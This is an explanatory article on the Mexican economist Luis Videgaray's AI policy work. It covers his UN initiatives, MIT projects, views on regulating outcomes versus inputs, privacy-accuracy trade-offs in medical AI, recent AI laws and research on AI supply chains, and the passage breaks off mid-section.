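# Luis Videgaray on AI policy for countries outside the United States and China

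## From the UN to MIT and the case for global rules, from 2017

Luis Videgaray is a Mexican economist and former cabinet minister who has worked on artificial intelligence policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2019. He is mainly concerned with countries other than the United States and China. Most of them will use AI that foreign companies build, and he asks what their governments should demand of those companies, which laws they can usefully pass at home, and what they could gain by acting together. He thinks guarantees and liability rules from the makers of AI matter more to these countries than their own models or data centres.

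Videgaray took a PhD in economics at MIT, then served as Mexico's finance minister from 2012 to 2016 and as its foreign minister in 2017 and 2018, when he led the Mexican side in the renegotiation of the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2023 he became a partner at the investment firm Affinity, where he leads the AI practice (World Economic Forum, *Luis Videgaray Caso*). He also co-founded Brain Co. with Affinity's founder, Jared Kushner, and the investor Elad Gil; the company helps governments and corporations deploy AI and has a partnership with OpenAI (Calcalist, *Jared Kushner and Elad Gil launch Brain Co*). This gives him a business interest in governments adopting AI, which is relevant to his more recent advice. In September 2020 four recent MIT graduates published an open letter in the student newspaper asking the university to end his appointments because of corruption allegations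 from his years in government (The Tech, *Why Luis Videgaray must leave MIT*, 2020). MIT's provost and two deans replied that Videgaray had publicly rejected the allegations, faced no charges and remained a welcome member of the university (Schmidt, Schmittlein and Huttenlocher, *Provost and deans of Sloan and College of Computing respond to letter*, 2020).

### The tools of AI policy

In an April 2024 Princeton webinar with the economist Markus Brunnermeier, Videgaray defined AI policy as public policy meant to shape the effects of AI, including increasing the benefits and containing the harm. He acknowledged that specialists have not agreed on a definition, and offered a list of tools instead.

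Governments can spend money on research and education, on connectivity and electricity for data centres, on subsidies such as those in the US CHIPS Act, or on stakes in young companies, which is more common in China than in the United States. They can also use AI themselves, in public services, official decisions and the armed forces. Videgaray pointed out that governments are such large customers that their choices influence which technologies spread. Their remaining tools are laws, regulations and international agreements.

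How much a country can do with each of these depends on how companies now build AI. A developer first trains a large, general system, called a base model or foundation model, on a very broad body of data. Other companies then build on it. They may train it further on a smaller set of examples, restrict its answers to a chosen collection of documents, or put it inside a product for a bank or a clinic. The initial training is very expensive, but the developer can spread that cost over every later use, which gives large developers an advantage over small ones.

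Videgaray said that until about 2012 most AI breakthroughs came from publicly funded research institutions. By 2024 universities were struggling to take part in developing base models, and he expected each of the next models to cost more than a billion dollars. He thought very large closed models probably had an edge over open-source ones, though he said the question was unsettled. If models cost that much, a mid-sized country can still use public money to pay for skills, connectivity and applications, but it can hardly afford to develop base models.

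He was much more hopeful about government use of AI. His example was the construction permit, which in most countries takes a long time, involves many documents and gives officials opportunities for corruption. Software that reviews the documents could make the process faster and easier to inspect. Regulating AI is harder for a country that is, in his terms, a taker of AI rather than a maker, because the companies it would like to regulate are abroad. That difficulty is a reason for international agreements, which Videgaray had tried to promote before he became an academic.

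### Mexico's initiative at the UN

In the webinar, Videgaray recalled proposing a UN initiative on AI in 2017, when he was foreign minister, to share knowledge and good practice, above all with emerging and less developed economies. He said that he spoke to an essentially empty audience, and that the initiative was then rejected because "artificial intelligence" did not sound serious to UN diplomats, many of whom associated it with the *Terminator* films.

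UN and Mexican government documents support part of this story and contradict another part. Mexico did avoid the term in public that autumn. Before the General Assembly's opening week, the foreign ministry announced in *Foreign Secretary Luis Videgaray Takes Part in the 72nd Session* that he would chair a meeting on "exponential technologies, innovation and automation". His speech to the Assembly, two days after an earthquake had killed hundreds of people in Mexico, dealt mostly with solidarity and multilateral cooperation. In the text the Mexican government published, he blames robots and automation for some of the job losses behind the public's turn against globalisation, but does not mention AI.

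The initiative survived, and in October Mexico presented a draft resolution, *Impact of rapid technological change*, to the UN General Assembly. Its sponsors included Brazil, Canada, France, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2017 as resolution 72/242.

The text that the UN General Assembly adopted does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". In the closest passage, on labour markets, the Assembly acknowledged that new technologies, particularly automation, could both transform and disrupt work. It encouraged states to keep considering how rapid technological change affects the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development aims for 2030. It asked the Technology Facilitation Mechanism and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development to do the same within their existing mandates and resources, and requested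 the Mechanism's findings by June 2018. States took on no obligations, and a special session on the subject was to be funded from outside the regular budget.

The UN was willing to discuss AI by name in 2017, which casts doubt on whether the term was really taboo. On 11 October 2017, the same month that Mexico presented its draft, the Assembly's economic committee and the UN's Economic and Social Council held a joint meeting on AI and development. According to IISD (2017), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed opened the meeting with a short conversation with Sophia, a robot made by Hanson Robotics. She asked the robot how the UN could help people without electricity or internet access. The robot's appearance lends some support to Videgaray's memory of the mood. Resolution 72/242 refers to the meeting by its official title, "The Future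 of Everything", but does not mention AI.

A proposal framed around AI probably met resistance, and Mexico then won support for a broader one. "Rejected" would then refer to the AI framing, though Videgaray did not mention the resolution that followed when he retold the story seven years later. His ministry gave a more positive account at the time. When he visited MIT as foreign minister to discuss the subject with academics, the Mexican government's *Foreign Secretary Videgaray Strengthens Ties with Mexicans, Officials and Academics in Boston* described the project as a Mexican initiative on technological change and AI that the UN had adopted. Videgaray is the only source for the empty hall.

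In June 2018 Mexico and Japan chaired the forum at which the UN bodies presented their first findings, and in October twenty countries took part in an Assembly debate on the subject. On 26 November the Assembly adopted a second Mexican text, resolution 73/17, which, unlike the first, referred specifically to AI. Mexico wrote in the UN Chronicle (2018), a UN magazine, that the group it had gathered around the issue included 34 countries. The resolution's most practical result was to keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda, through an invitation to hold a high-level debate at a later session.

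This succeeded in setting an agenda, which a middle-sized country can do at the UN with patience and a few allies. But it produced no rules, and Mexico, its sponsor, soon lost interest at home. Mexico had published Latin America's first national AI strategy in March 2018, but much of the government's digital work stopped after that year's elections, according to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, specialists who have written on the strategy's history.

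### The MIT project

Videgaray joined MIT in July 2019 to direct the AI Policy for the World Project, a collaboration between MIT's Sloan business school and its new Schwarzman College of Computing. More than 20 countries already had AI strategies by then, but he argued in MIT News' *Visiting lecturer to spearhead project exploring the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* that they lacked attention to geopolitics, meaning how relations between states affect the development and use of AI. He also wanted to include poor countries that were developing little AI but whose people would soon feel its effects.

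The project had three guiding principles: democratic values, diversity and inclusion, and de-escalation. On the first, Videgaray worried that some governments were already adopting AI for social control, and that its power to influence people could erode democracy where institutions were weak. Diversity and inclusion meant bringing in countries that AI would affect but that had no voice in the discussion. De-escalation meant encouraging states to cooperate on the technology and resisting the idea of an AI arms race.

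A government may not be able to follow all three at once. Videgaray himself saw this problem with personal data, where a country that places no real limits on its use may gain a competitive edge over one that protects privacy. A democracy that worries about falling behind therefore has a reason to loosen its protections. Cooperation would ease that pressure, but it would require democracies to deal with some of the governments whose use of AI they object to.

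Videgaray planned to finish the project within about a year, with a report of recommendations for national and local governments, businesses, international organisations and universities. The first findings were to be discussed at an MIT conference in the spring of 2020. The project would also examine what international agreements on AI might contain, without drafting any.

It is hard to tell from his later biographies what came of these plans. In January 2023 he gave a talk on AI policy to a business audience as the project's director, at the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *Geopolitics and Business Strategy* (2023). The biography for that event covers his ministries and awards but not the report or the conference. His World Economic Forum profile also omits them, though these omissions do not settle whether either took place. In the first half of 2026, two university web pages still listed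 him as director, the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *Mr. Luis Caso Videgaray* and MIT Sloan's *A good AI program must start with good data*, but the title is weak evidence that the project still has researchers and work in progress. His other policy work at MIT included the AI Policy Forum, from 2020.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

De-escalation has fared worst of the three principles. In 2019 Videgaray objected to the phrase "arms race" on practical grounds. If governments believe that they must win at all costs, he said, they will treat privacy, bias and the transparency of algorithms as secondary, and people around the world will live with the results. By this reasoning, the competition does harm even if it never leads to war or produces a winner.

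By April 2024 his description of the contest had changed. He told the Princeton audience that a few years earlier most observers had seen the two superpowers as evenly matched, but that generative AI had since put the United States ahead because most of its development had happened there. Washington was restricting exports to China of advanced semiconductors and the equipment for making them, and academics in the two countries were talking to each other much less. The expected source of advantage had also shifted from loosely protected data, which Videgaray had pointed to in 2019, to chips, the target of the controls he described in 2024.

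The American lead in computing was still large in late 2026. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares only two sites, so it does not measure the gap between the two countries. China's shortage of chips has also not produced an equally large gap in models. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that China's best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Videgaray's 2024 judgement is therefore more accurate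 for hardware than for models.

China, like the United States, is moving to control AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. It leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Companies in a third country could go on using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but they might need Beijing's permission to run a copy on servers in their own country. The rivalry would then affect the terms on which countries get AI from either side, even if they had hoped to stay out of it.

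It is harder to establish whether competition has also made governments careless about privacy and bias. Videgaray worded his warning as a conditional and did not say how to measure such carelessness.

### The argument for global rules

Brunnermeier asked in the webinar whether smaller emerging economies had more to gain from a global framework than the countries that make AI. Videgaray agreed and added that most countries are small when it comes to AI. Many of these countries are not small in trade or diplomacy. A government's authority generally ends at its border, but its citizens may use a model built by a foreign company and run on machines in another country. A company can ignore the demands of one such market more easily than those of fifty. Videgaray concluded that most of the world would benefit from global regulation of AI.

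Videgaray also said clearly that global rules would be very hard to get. The countries that build the technology have the least to gain from common rules, and the rules would not work without them. He had opened the same talk by saying that nobody really knows how to regulate AI, and he agreed wholeheartedly with Brunnermeier that it is useful for countries to try different approaches and learn from one another. If they are right, a detailed global rulebook could spread one mistake everywhere and end those experiments, a difficulty Videgaray did not address directly. The two positions fit together best if the global rules are few and limited to matters that no country can handle alone, with the rest left to national law.

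It is also unclear who should write such rules. In a poll of the webinar's audience, 40% wanted the UN or the G20 to lead, and 30% preferred something modelled on the Geneva Conventions. Another 16% chose the G7 or the OECD, groups of mostly rich countries with similar values, and 14% chose a body like the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation.

Videgaray cited lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, as evidence of the difficulty. States have discussed them in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons. By his account, the talks began in 2018 and aimed for a result by the end of 2019, but had produced none by April 2024. He suggested that if governments cannot agree about one use of AI that is so plainly dangerous, broader agreements will be even harder to reach.

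On 21 November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. It counted 13 years of discussion, which means the talks began well before the date Videgaray gave and makes their record look worse than he had said. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts keep to their schedule, the text will arrive about nine years after the deadline Videgaray mentioned. The slow pace supports his view that agreement is very difficult, though the Geneva decision suggests it is not impossible.

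Countries were similarly divided over AI in nuclear weapons. In the General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, delegates adopted a draft resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of these weapons. It demanded continued human control and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, so a country's size and power do not explain every vote. Still, the result is close to what one would expect from Videgaray's argument. Most countries want a rule, but several of the countries it would govern do not, and a General Assembly resolution cannot compel them.

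The UN has gone further on civilian AI than it was willing to in 2017. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments on how to govern it. Both give countries without large AI companies a seat and a source of expert advice, which is much of what Mexico had asked for, but neither can make binding rules. In October 2026 the Security Council debated the existential risks of AI. The following week Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, wrote in El Economista's *Supervisión global de la IA ahora* (2026) that there was still no answer to a question she and the economist Mariana Mazzucato had asked several years earlier about who will take charge if something goes wrong.

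## From AI principles to AI laws, from 2020

With global rules so far off, national governments made most decisions about AI, and from 2020 much of Videgaray's work concerned the laws they might write. On 19 February 2020 he gave a public talk at MIT titled "From Principles to Implementation: The Challenge of AI Policy Around the World". The Boston Calendar's *Starr Forum* (2020) lists Kenneth Oye, an MIT political scientist who works on technology policy, alongside him. In May Videgaray addressed a business audience on whether companies could turn the coming regulations into a competitive advantage, according to the abstract in the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *Innovations in Management* (2020).

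His teaching was also closer to business than to law. He started at MIT Sloan alongside the economist Simon Johnson. MIT Sloan's *Courses and Programs* for 2020–21 lists both men and Jonathan Ruane as recent teachers of Global Business of AI & Robotics, in which students with no technical background looked for the near-term opportunities and obstacles in selling these technologies around the world. Videgaray and Johnson also taught a course on blockchain and money that included cryptocurrency regulation.

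Videgaray did most of his work on designing AI laws at the AI Policy Forum, which MIT's college of computing formed in late 2020. He led it with the computer scientist Aleksander Madry and Asu Ozdaglar, who headed MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. The forum set up task forces on mobility, finance and health care, and planned to turn their findings into a toolkit for policymakers explaining the main trade-offs in each field. It held symposia in May 2021 and May 2022, and a summit planned for late 2021 took place in September 2022. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT AI Policy Forum* lists these three events in the past tense and no later ones.

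### Why principles are easier than laws

Governments began with national AI strategies, the first in 2017. More than 50 countries or regions had one by late 2024. Videgaray told the Princeton webinar that these documents had affected public spending and the government's own use of AI, but had done very little for regulation. Lists of principles followed, more than a hundred by his count. The OECD's 2019 list, probably the most influential, includes privacy, fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability.

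Videgaray suggested reading the word "principles" as "desires". Governments with very different priorities can sign a non-binding list because it can include everything they want, even if some of those desires conflict. A law has to settle what a company must do when two desires conflict, so some groups lose. The behaviour of lobbyists fits this account. Videgaray thought interest groups had paid little attention to the strategies and principles, but they were very active when the European Union negotiated its AI Act.

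Julie Bishop, a former Australian foreign minister who sat on the Forum's steering committee, said at the 2021 symposium that officials who agree AI should be fair must still decide what counts as fair (Government Technology, *From Principle to Practice*, 2021). Officials may therefore agree on the wording of some principles but not on their meaning. Lawmakers can still use the documents, as the EU did when it modelled its legal definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's.

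### Privacy, accuracy and fairness

Videgaray's main example came from medicine. He said in 2021 that almost everyone favours protecting patients' data, but that the best techniques for doing so make diagnostic models less accurate, which can lead to deaths.

The technique he later named is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can influence a model. Suppose a hospital could train a model on a set of records D, and again on a set D′ that differs only by one patient. If M is the training method, it satisfies differential privacy when, for every possible set of results S,

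Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller one gives stronger protection. The number δ, normally tiny, allows for some chance that the guarantee fails. Leaving δ aside, with ε at 1, one patient's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε at 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, a much weaker guarantee on paper, though a real attacker may achieve far less than the formula allows.

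Models learn through many small corrections, each calculated from examples in the training data. To meet the limit, engineers cap the correction that any one example can cause and add random noise. This hides the individual patient but also some of the medical pattern.

The amount of accuracy lost to differential privacy varies a great deal. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* and found that models often remained clinically acceptable with ε around 10, but frequently lost a lot of accuracy with ε around 1. In one study of brain scans, accuracy was 90.1% without differential privacy, 90% with ε at 10 and 81.6% with ε at 1. A model for skin images fell from 69% to 61% with ε at 10, and to about 43% with ε at 3.

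A larger experiment helps to explain the differences. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) used 591,884 chest X-rays from four countries. The researchers took models with different earlier training and trained them to recognise five findings. The score is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks an X-ray with a given finding above one without it, so 50 is no better than guessing.

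| Earlier training | Score without privacy | Score with ε ≤ 1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 | 5.1 |
| Labelled chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 84.4 | 77.2 | 7.3 |
| Unlabelled everyday images | 85.7 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Labelled everyday images | 84.6 | 66.8 | 17.8 |
| None | 63.9 | 52.1 | 11.8 |

(Averages over five datasets; some losses differ slightly from the rounded scores.)

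The conflict Videgaray described is real, but its size depends heavily on the model a hospital starts from, especially where data are scarce. On the smallest of the five datasets, from Vietnam, strict privacy cut the score of the model first trained on labelled everyday images from 88.5 to 59.4. The model first trained on chest X-rays fell only from 94.3 to 90.5. That advantage came from 153,255 American X-rays used without differential privacy, so the patients in those X-rays did not get the same protection.

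Videgaray also said that differential privacy can worsen bias. The technique limits the influence of each training example and adds noise, so a model learns a small group's patterns less well than the majority's, which appear in many more examples. Several of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed found wider gaps between groups, but only a minority of the studies measured fairness at all. This evidence supports his claim but doesn't show how often differential privacy worsens bias.

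Technical work can estimate the risk of an attack at each privacy budget, but it cannot determine which budget a government should choose. The 2024 imaging study *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* calls the exact setting a matter of policy. Videgaray concluded that countries can share principles and still need different policies. A place with plenty of well-trained doctors can be demanding about an AI diagnosis because its patients have a good alternative. Where a patient may never see a specialist, even an imperfect tool could be a large improvement.

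It is less clear how a shortage of doctors should affect a government's privacy rules. If an imperfect tool is much better than nothing, the country can accept some loss of accuracy and protect its patients' data strictly. But if there is no doctor to catch the tool's mistakes, accuracy matters more, and the country may have to loosen its privacy protections. Government Technology reports Videgaray's general point without saying which case he had in mind. Governments or companies could also use local need to excuse weak protection for people who had no say in the decision.

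MIT News' *Exploring emerging topics in artificial intelligence policy* reported in 2022 that the Forum's health care group wanted more medical data made available to researchers and fewer obstacles to using data that the US government had paid for. The group also asked for a careful look at the ethics of data sharing.

### Four camps and the argument over AI safety

Videgaray told the Princeton audience that people approach AI policy from four camps, each with different worries. The AI ethics camp deals with harms that already exist, such as biased or unexplained decisions and manipulation. The AI safety camp worries about systems that act autonomously, copy themselves or improve themselves, and ultimately about threats to human existence. Economists think about jobs, inequality, concentrated markets and financial stability, and the geopolitical camp thinks about security and strategic advantage.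 In a poll on what regulation should focus on, 52% of the audience chose ethics, 32% safety, 10% economics and 6% geopolitics. The result surprised Brunnermeier, who took the audience to be mostly economists.

When Videgaray joined MIT in 2019, most AI policy work was about ethics. He said that computer scientists would have had little interest in discussing existential risk in 2020, and that the speed of recent progress changed their minds. He took the concern seriously enough to count the people who hold it as a separate camp. But he also sympathised with the ethics camp's complaint that talk of safety can distract from present harms, and that some people, whom he did not name, raise it for that purpose.

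People who work on AI safety reply that some failures could not be undone, so waiting for proof of harm would mean acting too late. The research needed to control more capable systems also takes years. They can add that much of the work serves both sides, since an inspector who can test a model before release can look for racial bias as well as dangerous behaviour. A company may well find it convenient to talk about distant dangers, but its motives are not evidence of whether those dangers are real.

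In 2024 Videgaray placed autonomy among the problems of the future, but by late 2026 companies were selling AI agents that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The complaint is more persuasive as a point about scarce staff. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists cannot study everything, and for a country that builds no base models, biased lending software may be a more useful place to start than self-improving AI.

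### Four choices in an AI law

Videgaray set out three choices for lawmakers in the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Q&A* (2022): whether rules should be binding, whether one law should cover every sector, and whether to regulate what goes into a system or what comes out of it. By 2024 he had added a fourth, who enforces the rules. His slides for a lecture in Barbados that November, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Videgaray, 2024), apply the scheme to several countries.

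China was the first country Videgaray knew of to pass AI laws, and he cited it to counter what he saw as a misconception that it gains an advantage by leaving AI unregulated. Its rules for recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see online, require developers to register algorithms with social impact, submit training data and assess their own security. The rules also let users switch recommendations off and limit algorithms that create exploitative conditions for delivery workers. Videgaray doubted that democracies could copy them, because they require providers to promote "mainstream value orientations". By contrast, in April 2024 he described India, South Korea and Israel as having no plans for AI laws.

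Videgaray distinguished between horizontal rules, which cover all sectors, and vertical rules, which cover particular uses. The EU AI Act is horizontal and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, with bans at the top and strict duties for high-risk systems. Brazil's draft took a similar approach. The United States instead had vertical rules, such as Colorado's on insurance and New York City's on hiring. Videgaray thought that a horizontal law wins political attention more easily but that vertical rules probably work better in practice, because the same software poses different problems in a bank and a school. The Forum had taken a similar view in 2021, when MIT AeroAstro's *MIT researchers* announced the Forum's first recommendations and said that a single national AI policy was unlikely.

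China's rules do not fit either description well. Its government has regulated one type of technology at a time, first recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media and generative AI. A purely vertical system also has trouble covering base models, because a banking regulator can question a bank about its chatbot but may have no authority over the company that built the underlying model.

For enforcement, the EU created an AI Office and an AI Board, and told member states to name national authorities. Videgaray expected existing agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, and the courts to handle enforcement in the United States. An MIT group favoured the same approach in December 2023, in policy briefs described in MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI*. Existing regulators know their sectors, though they may lack people who understand AI. A new agency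 can concentrate that expertise, but in a small country it would probably compete with the health and banking regulators for the same few specialists.

Videgaray called the fourth choice, whether to regulate inputs or outcomes, the critical one. He described the EU as regulating inputs, above all the quality of training data, on the theory that a model trained on clean and representative data will treat people fairly. This description simplifies the Act. Its risk levels depend mostly on what a system is for, and developers of high-risk systems must also meet standards for accuracy and human oversight. The Brazilian draft combined the two approaches by requiring a risk assessment before any AI system reached the market and imposing strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless.

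### The case for regulating outcomes

Videgaray prefers to regulate outcomes, and his example is a refused loan. The law can forbid a bank to turn down applicants because of their race, whether a clerk or an algorithm decides. US consumer finance law also had a doctrine of disparate impact, which could make a lender liable for a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the lender could justify it. Regulators could apply such rules to AI without waiting for a new statute.

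The same example covers explanations, because lenders in the United States and many other countries must tell customers why they were refused. In 2022, in MIT News' *Q&A*, Videgaray noted that banks would find this harder as they relied more on models they could not interpret, and suggested that new standards and tools might be necessary. By 2024 he was saying that US authorities had told banks that "the algorithm said so" was not an acceptable answer. He counts explainability as an outcome here, but the duty also restricts the design, because a bank that must give true reasons cannot use a model that provides none, however accurate it is.

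Videgaray distrusted input rules partly because technology moves faster than legislatures, which he thought should not pass laws in a hurry. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and legislators had to amend it when generative AI arrived. Another reason was that developers do not fully understand how their models work. Videgaray compared this with the battery, which Alessandro Volta invented in 1800 and explained wrongly; a correct explanation took about 60 years. California's SB 1047, a bill that failed in 2024, illustrates his concern about input rules. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, so a company that found a cheaper way to train an equally powerful model could have avoided the bill's requirements.

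Videgaray's best-known comparison is between AI and scissors, which are useful in kitchens, factories and operating theatres but can also kill. Countries punish murder and hold surgeons liable for malpractice rather than trying to list the uses of scissors in a dedicated law. Brunnermeier objected that people know what scissors can do, whereas nobody knows everything AI can do. Videgaray agreed, and said he meant scissors only as an example of a technology with many uses.

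The comparison has another weakness. Surgical mistakes can kill, so society does not rely on malpractice suits alone. Surgeons need a licence before they operate, and health authorities regulate surgical instruments as medical devices. At the Forum's 2022 symposium, Eva Kaili, then a vice president of the European Parliament, wanted AI regulated in the same way, and compared it to medicines that Europeans trust because someone has checked them. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain said that technology regulation seems to have two phases, one when it is too early to tell and one when it is too late to act. He thought some early regulation might be justified because there is no phase in between.

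Liability can prevent harm if a company expects to pay for the damage and so takes care in advance, but payment cannot undo a catastrophe. Liability also works less well when the damage would exceed the company's assets, or when victims cannot prove what caused it. Opaque models make the cause harder to prove, so the lack of understanding that Videgaray cites against input rules also weakens liability.

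His preference is easier to defend against this objection if one separates what a government regulates from when it acts. A government can test outcomes before a product goes on sale, as drug regulators do with clinical trials, without prescribing how the developer builds it. A regulator could, for example, test a lending model for discrimination on past applications before the lender uses it on customers. The objection applies to Videgaray's examples because most of them involve courts and regulators acting after a product is in use.

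Outcome rules also need a government willing to enforce them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. A lender's software could then produce the same unequal results with less risk of a federal case.

### The laws since 2024

Videgaray's description of South Korea was soon out of date. In December 2024, eight months after the webinar, its legislature passed a broad AI law that moved the country from voluntary to binding rules. The law, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places duties on the operators of "high-impact" systems and requires labels on AI-generated content. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), far below Europe's penalties.

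India's approach has changed less than once seemed likely. Videgaray noted in his Barbados slides that in March 2024 the government had told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable models to Indian users. The government dropped that requirement within weeks. National guidelines issued in November 2025 rely on existing laws and do not call for a separate AI law for now. Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill on 10 December 2024, about two weeks after the Barbados lecture, and sent it to the lower house.

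Videgaray was roughly right about the timetable for Europe's AI Act but out of date about the fines. He said in April 2024 that the Act would take effect in two years. It formally entered into force that August and applies in stages, with the bans starting in February 2025 and duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The 6% maximum in his slides comes from the 2021 draft. The final Act allows fines of up to 7%, or €35 million if that is more, for prohibited uses. The rules for high-risk systems have proved harder to bring in. In November 2025 the Commission proposed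 postponing them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. That delay supports his worry about slow lawmaking, but it does not show that the rules would fail once in force.

Videgaray's forecast that the United States would not soon pass a federal AI law has held. After its governor vetoed SB 1047, California passed a narrower law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In Congress, three major proposals for the most advanced models were pending on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, whereas Videgaray described a country that relied on existing agencies.

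Proposals in Congress differ on how early the government should step in. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to combining Videgaray's liability rules with the checks his critics want. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

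## Research on AI supply chains, from 2023

Liability is hard to assign when several companies have worked on one product. Videgaray raised this problem in a September 2022 interview for the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. He said financial technology companies were supplying large banks and small credit unions with underwriting tools, software that helps decide who gets a loan. He asked who would be responsible for an AI system's faults after several layers of outsourcing, and how regulators could still protect fairness and financial stability.

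In *The AI Supply Chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti divide the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, base models and applications. Adaptation comes between the last two. A lending tool like the one Videgaray described might now start with a base model that one company trains on another's computers. A financial technology firm might then adapt the model using records of past loans and sell the result to a credit union, which would set the score an applicant needs.

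Suppose the tool turns down too many people from one district. The fault could lie in the base model, the loan records or the credit union's cut-off score. The credit union has to explain the refusal to the customer, but it cannot inspect the model. The firm that sold the tool can inspect only its own work, and the base model's developer never designed it for lending. Responsibility becomes unclear when the company that owes a duty to the customer cannot see or change the part that caused the harm.

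### The "On AI Deployment" essays

Videgaray pursued the question with five computer scientists: Sarah Cen, Aspen Hopkins, Andrew Ilyas, Isabella Struckman and Aleksander Madry. Their series of online essays followed Madry's testimony to a US House subcommittee in March 2023. All six wrote the first two essays, published on 3 April. *On AI Deployment* (Cen, Hopkins et al., 2023) argued that the public was debating what AI could do while neglecting who puts it into use and how. The second essay introduced AI supply chains.

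The team varied after that, according to the index of Thoughts on AI Policy's *On AI Deployment Series*. Hopkins, Struckman, Madry and Videgaray published a dataset of supply chains in May and later an essay distinguishing supply chains from value chains. Cen, Hopkins, Struckman and Videgaray published *Three proposals for regulating AI* in August 2023.

The economic argument is in two essays. In the first, *Who will provide AI to the world?* (2023), Hopkins, Ilyas, Madry, Struckman and Videgaray asked whether a handful of companies would come to control the supply of base models. They thought trade secrets and talented staff rarely protect a leader for long, since secrets leak and staff leave. Lasting concentration usually comes from the technology itself, and they examined three ways this could happen.

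Scale was one factor favoring large AI developers. A toy factory that keeps hiring eventually gets less from each new worker, which gives smaller rivals a chance. AI developers had not yet visibly reached that point, and nobody knew when they would. The argument holds even if returns to scale eventually diminish, because under this uncertainty only a very rich company can risk a huge sum on a larger model that may turn out no better.

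Another was a feedback loop in data: more users provide more training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. This requires a model that learns from its users and improves fast enough for them to notice. In 2023 developers were updating popular models every few weeks, which the authors thought might be too slow. The remaining possibility was lock-in, since a company that has built its product around the quirks of one model may find it expensive to switch, especially if its product also works with other products built on that model. The authors concluded that it was too early to predict concentration, but that governments could not rule it out.

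*Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (Cen, Hopkins, Ilyas, Struckman and Videgaray, June 2023) examines the companies that build on base models. These companies benefit greatly, because adapting an existing model takes far less data and computing than training one. They can also buy intermediate tools, such as a résumé summariser for a hiring product. As their products improve, competitors have to join the supply chain too.

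If only a few companies supply the base models, they can raise prices until they capture most of their customers' profits. They can also favour some customers over others, or launch competing products. They can change a model without notice or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its original Codex coding model. Most important for Videgaray's later advice, they can pass liability down the chain through terms of service that customers have no power to negotiate. Videgaray and his co-authors wanted regulators to monitor suppliers' prices, updates, liability terms and preferential treatment, and antitrust authorities to be sceptical when AI companies buy businesses at other levels of the chain.

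That last recommendation has a drawback, which follows from a point the authors made in a footnote. Suppose customers buy 10 − P units of a product at price P, and production costs nothing. A monopoly that owns the whole chain would charge 5. If one monopoly sells the model and another sells the product, the first charges the second 5, and the second charges customers 7.5. A merger could therefore lower prices where both levels are already monopolies. It would do more harm where the downstream market is competitive, as the authors expected it to be in AI.

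### A supply chain as a graph

The same six people later put the idea into mathematical form. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, represent a supply chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a dataset or a model, and an arrow from u to v means that someone used u to make v. A simple lending tool would look like this:

web text → base model → lending tool ← loan records

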